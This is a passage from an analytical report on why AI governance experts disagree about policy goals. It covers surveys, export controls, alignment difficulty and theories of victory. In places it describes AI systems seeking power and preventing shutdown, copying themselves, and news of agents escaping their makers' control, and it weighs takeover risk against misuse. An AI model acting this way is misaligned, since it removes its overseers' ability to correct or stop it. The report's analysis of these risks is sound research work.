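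The breadth of the subject does not seem to matter much by itself. In 2023, 70% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more, and Portfolio reports 72% in the 2024 survey. More safety research is at least as broad a goal as slower AI progress. The important difference may be that Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising risk, so the benefit was part of the definition. They did not ask whether some of this research would also make AI more capable, a possibility that led Muehlhauser to worry that loosely specified funding could do harm.

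Differences between the samples may also help explain the contrast. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their work on safety and governance, while AI Impacts invited researchers with technical publications, many of whom may never have studied policy. But these differences can't be the whole explanation, because governance specialists are also divided over pace, as Muehlhauser found, and technical researchers largely agree about safety research.

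Schuett and colleagues took many of their 50 statements from practices that AI companies already followed or planned to adopt, and about half of their respondents worked at such companies. Uuk and colleagues included only measures that they saw as plausibly linked to lower risk, and favoured ones that experts had recommended before. Because the researchers had left out many doubtful ideas, both surveys were likely to find support for the ideas that remained, whatever form the questions took.

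Experts can give very different answers to similar questions that are worded differently. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When others answered a similar question about every occupation, the date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys, along with the risk that samples over-represent optimists about the field. Portfolio gives another example from a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern about AI when they could write any answer.

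The pace question also makes people choose between faster and slower AI development, whereas a respondent could endorse all 50 practices. Some of the disagreement about pace may therefore come from having to choose, which also seemed to reduce agreement among the specialists surveyed by Uuk and colleagues.

Timing explains less, because only about five months separated the GovAI survey from the 2023 question about pace, and answers to that question had barely changed 14 months later. Timing is a bigger problem when comparing those surveys with the polls of autumn 2026, which followed months of news about AI agents escaping their makers' control.

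A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could randomly split one group of specialists in two and show both halves the same list of practices and goals. One half would say whether companies or governments should adopt each item, and the other half would say whether the world would be better if they did. If hidden side effects are important, support should be lower in the second half. About 70 people in each half would usually be enough to detect a fall from 85% support to 65%. The GovAI survey, with 51 respondents, would have been too small. AI Impacts already gives different wordings to random groups of researchers, so it could run this test without a larger survey.

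## The beliefs that change a goal's sign

People who all want AI to turn out well for humanity can still disagree about whether it should develop faster or slower, often because they expect different things to happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found this pattern in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, then compared optimists' reasoning with pessimists'.

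About 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

The language models had to infer many values that guests left unstated, so they may have missed some moral disagreement. But they found much more of it in a debate about AI companions, where about a third of the disagreements concerned values. Although the guests were discussing how dangerous AI is rather than which policies to support, four beliefs about the danger and the people managing it can each change whether a governance goal seems helpful or harmful.

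### How soon transformative AI arrives

Export controls on advanced chips could help if transformative AI arrives soon and do harm if it arrives late. The controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI arrives within five years, that industry may still be too small to matter, and the United States may keep its lead through the most dangerous period. If transformative AI takes 25 years, China may be making plenty of advanced chips, and the United States would then have lost both its lead and the influence it had as China's supplier.

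Suppose the controls produce 10 units of benefit if transformative AI arrives soon and four units of harm if it arrives late. For someone who thinks there is a 35% chance that it arrives soon, the expected value is (0.35 × 10) − (0.65 × 4) = 0.9 units. For someone who puts the chance at 25%, it is −0.5 units. Their forecasts differ by only ten percentage points, yet they disagree about whether the goal helps or harms.

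In general, if a goal does an amount of good G when some belief is true and an amount of harm H when it is false, its expected value is positive only if the probability of the belief is greater than

H / (G + H)

In the example this threshold is about 29%. People on either side of it can agree about everything else and still want opposite policies.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each arrival date is and how much a strategy could achieve if that date is right. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* adds that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, which affects how people should divide their efforts as a group. Some people could prepare for an early arrival and others for a late one. This works well when a wrong forecast merely makes a project useless, but less well for a goal like export controls,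 because people preparing for a late arrival might be trying to undo what the others had achieved.

### How hard alignment is

People's beliefs about how hard alignment is can change whether they see slowing AI down as helpful or harmful. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that if alignment is easy, transformative AI might be good in expectation, so people might prefer it sooner. A delay would then postpone the benefits without making AI much safer.

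If alignment is hard but researchers could solve it with a few more years of work, a slowdown that gives them those years could prevent a catastrophe. But if the problem would take a century, a two-year slowdown would achieve almost nothing by itself. It could also do harm by using up political support for a longer halt, or by persuading the public that somebody had dealt with the danger. People who think alignment is easy and people who think it is extremely hard can therefore both oppose a short slowdown because of those beliefs.

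### Which catastrophe is likeliest

Even alignment research, which looks like one of the safest goals to support, can seem helpful or harmful depending on whether people expect AI to escape human control or to obey the wrong humans. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that both risks are serious and that reducing one can increase the other.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's case for the risk of losing control relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to seek power and resources. An AI system with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making money could both benefit from having more computers and from preventing people from switching the systems off. Critics reply that extreme power might be no more useful to such a system than a moderate amount, or that more specialised methods would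 serve its goals better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a sufficiently superior system would give up little by seeking power and could do more specialised work at the same time. They consider the argument credible but not established.

A system that reliably does what its operators want avoids this danger, but it also gives those operators enormous power. A would-be dictator can't use AI systems that ignore his instructions, but with obedient ones he may no longer need the soldiers and officials who could have refused to help him. Someone who mainly fears war might worry that a government would be quicker to attack if it trusted its AI weapons.

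In this invented example, better alignment techniques cut the risk of an AI takeover by 40% but raise the risk of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 5%. The table adds the two risks, ignoring any overlap.

| Takeover risk before | Takeover risk after | Misuse risk before | Misuse risk after | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% | 5% | 2 points lower |
| 2% | 1.2% | 3% | 5% | 1.2 points higher |

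The techniques have the same effects in both rows, and only the initial risk of a takeover differs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment approaches plausibly increase misuse, but some could avoid doing so, and they do not conclude that researchers should give up on alignment. They recommend work on making models robust, on controlling AI systems by means other than alignment, and especially on good governance. A funder who accepts their argument could still support alignment research, but would have more reason to fund protections against misuse alongside it.

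### How far to trust governments and companies

Muehlhauser's 2023 list included ways to shut down large computing clusters and training runs quickly. If officials are competent and well-meaning, this power lets them stop a dangerous system before it spreads. Incompetent officials might shut down a careful developer and miss a reckless one. Officials with bad motives could gain power for themselves by threatening to shut a company down unless it gave them private access to its models.

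Hiring better staff would help with incompetence but might make a badly motivated government more dangerous, because it would know which companies to threaten. Courts and legislatures with the power to review shutdown orders would be better protection against that danger.

People also have to compare officials with the company leaders who would otherwise decide. Someone with a low opinion of government may still support a shutdown power if they think companies would ignore warnings to beat their competitors. The same power may seem like an unnecessary danger to someone who trusts the leading companies, even if they think officials are fairly capable.

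### Theories of victory

A theory of victory has to combine these beliefs into a plan. In another forum post, Convergence Analysis divides such a plan into an "endgame", a state in which existential risk from AI is negligible, and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame has to be very safe because small risks add up over time. A 1% annual risk of catastrophe would come to about 63% over a century. The endgame should also leave people free to change course later, so a safe but permanent dictatorship would not count.

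The post describes three theories of victory:

- Under a moratorium, countries agree to stop AI development beyond some limit and keep it stopped until they have strong safeguards. This needs unprecedented cooperation and tight control of computing power.
- An "AI leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, with enough power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer could create it alone, or several could do so together. Any mistake in its design might be permanent.
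- Under defensive acceleration, governments and companies develop protective technologies, such as better cybersecurity and defences against pandemics, faster than dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the term. The plan could fail because companies have weak incentives to put defence first, and because people often cannot tell in advance whether a technology will favour attackers or defenders.

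People proposed plans like the first two for nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein wanted a world government, while Bertrand Russell suggested in 1945 that the United States could use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to force other countries to disarm.

The table gives the likely sign of three goals under each theory. The signs are this report's own analysis. Convergence Analysis did not rate these goals.

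| Goal | Moratorium | AI leviathan | Defensive acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| More government attention | Positive: only governments can negotiate and enforce a worldwide limit | Probably negative: more governments would try to build the leviathan first | Probably positive: governments can pay for defences that companies neglect |
| Slower AI progress worldwide | Positive: diplomats get more time before AI passes the limit | Probably positive: the builders get more time to make sure they can control it | Probably negative: defenders wait longer for the AI tools they need |
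| A larger lead for one country | Probably negative: the leader gives up more by stopping, and rivals have more reason to distrust its offer | Positive: the builder must be far enough ahead to stop everyone else | Uncertain: the leader could spread defences quickly or develop new weapons |

None of the goals is clearly positive under all three theories, and several of the signs depend on details. Slower progress helps the builders of a leviathan only if their rivals slow down too. It hurts defensive acceleration only if new AI would help defenders more than attackers, which is what supporters of that plan hope to achieve.

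Convergence Analysis suggests that people unsure which theory is best could choose work that helps several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk. Government attention looks less favourable in the table, which is based on one country building the leviathan alone. If several governments built it together, they would all need to take an interest, so government attention would probably help.

The choice of theory also depends on beliefs about alignment. To decide whether an AI leviathan is worth building, people should compare the chance that the first transformative system has dangerous goals with the chance that a moratorium fails without a leviathan, and then consider how bad each failure would be. Convergence Analysis instead says a leviathan isn't worth building if dangerous goals are more likely than a successful moratorium without one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system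 has dangerous goals and a 20% chance that the moratorium succeeds. This rule would reject the leviathan, even though it would succeed 70% of the time if nothing else could go wrong.

### A survey of why AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and estimates that about 10% responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

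Respondents rated how well they knew four safety concepts and four ordinary machine learning concepts. They also said when they thought people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short article that Field assigned at random.

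Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and were more concerned about catastrophe. The clusters overlapped on some questions. For instance, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

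Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew safety concepts better were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

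Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with safety research, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. The correlations are also weak. The strongest that Field reports between familiarity with a safety concept and one of these beliefs is −0.30, so familiarity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in answers. Reading a single article made little difference to people's opinions, although one short article is a weak test of how a thorough education in the subject would affect them.

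The survey had no questions about licensing, export controls or any other governance goal, so it cannot show which goals experts consider harmful. The closest question was about when to build AGI. People who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 out of 5 on average, while people who never wanted anyone to build it rated it 1.8. This fits the idea that beliefs about control affect whether people think slowing AI down helps or harms. But wanting AGI soon could also make it easier for people to believe that they could switch it off.

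Unfamiliarity with basic safety concepts also cannot explain the disagreement Muehlhauser found among AI governance veterans, who presumably knew those concepts. The survey included too few safety researchers to show much about how they differ from one another.

### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning can make these disagreements easier to manage. Planners choose a few important uncertainties, combine their possible values into scenarios and ask how a policy would work in each. Convergence Analysis recommends this method because neither AI experts nor experienced forecasters have predicted AI developments reliably.

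One of its examples combines three arrival dates for AGI with three levels of alignment difficulty, which gives nine scenarios. Considering the two together is important because someone might prefer late AGI to early AGI, and easy alignment to hard alignment, but still want AGI early if alignment is easy.

Planners can handle nine scenarios by hand, but the number grows quickly. If each of the four beliefs discussed above had three possible values, there would be 81 scenarios. Convergence Analysis cites a study of European competition law whose five sets of possibilities gave 486 combinations, and another study whose 14 uncertainties gave more than 15 million. The second study used expert forecasts and a computer to reduce the combinations to four representative futures. That made the problem manageable, but scenario planning was meant to reduce reliance on expert forecasts.

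Scenario planning can show people who disagree about export controls that they agree about what the controls would do in each scenario and disagree only about when transformative AI will arrive. It will not settle that disagreement, because it cannot show which scenario is most likely. They might still look for a version of the policy that does less harm if transformative AI arrives late, such as controls that end after a few years unless Congress renews them. Planners may also find goals that help in nearly every scenario, though those goals could be rather vague.

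### Studying one disputed belief

Researchers can instead study a single belief that divides people, in the hope that an answer would narrow their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, in April and May 2023. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions, usually answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds.

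The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the small changes, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. This is another reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is the main cause of disagreement about AI risk.

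One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The most useful questions for concerned participants were about progress in alignment, while those for sceptics were about whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways or new lethal technologies would be developed. Research that resolved one group's doubts might therefore leave the other group's opinions unchanged.

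The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed less about whether powerful AI was coming than about what would follow. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

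The institute's participants started from different assumptions, which may help explain why this much debate did not produce more agreement. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same assumptions and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality. Bostrom and colleagues cite this proof but doubt how relevant it is in practice, partly because people start with different assumptions.

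Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory applied. That could be useful in AI governance even if nobody changed sides, because a funder needs to know under what conditions a goal would do harm.

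Research on a single belief can also affect a decision without fully resolving the disagreement about that belief. In the export control example, someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives soon would change their mind about the policy if new evidence raised this to 30%, but the same evidence wouldn't change the policy view of someone who started at 2%. Such research is most valuable when many people are close to the threshold, so researchers should ask what would change people's views of a policy as well as their estimates of the risk.

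In 2021, Muehlhauser suspected that consensus had fallen as more people joined the discussion, which gives some reason for caution about both methods. But a loss of consensus doesn't necessarily mean that people understood the problem less well. If five people agree about a goal and five newcomers disagree, consensus falls even though nobody has changed their mind. The newcomers may have noticed a way the goal could do harm that the original five had missed.
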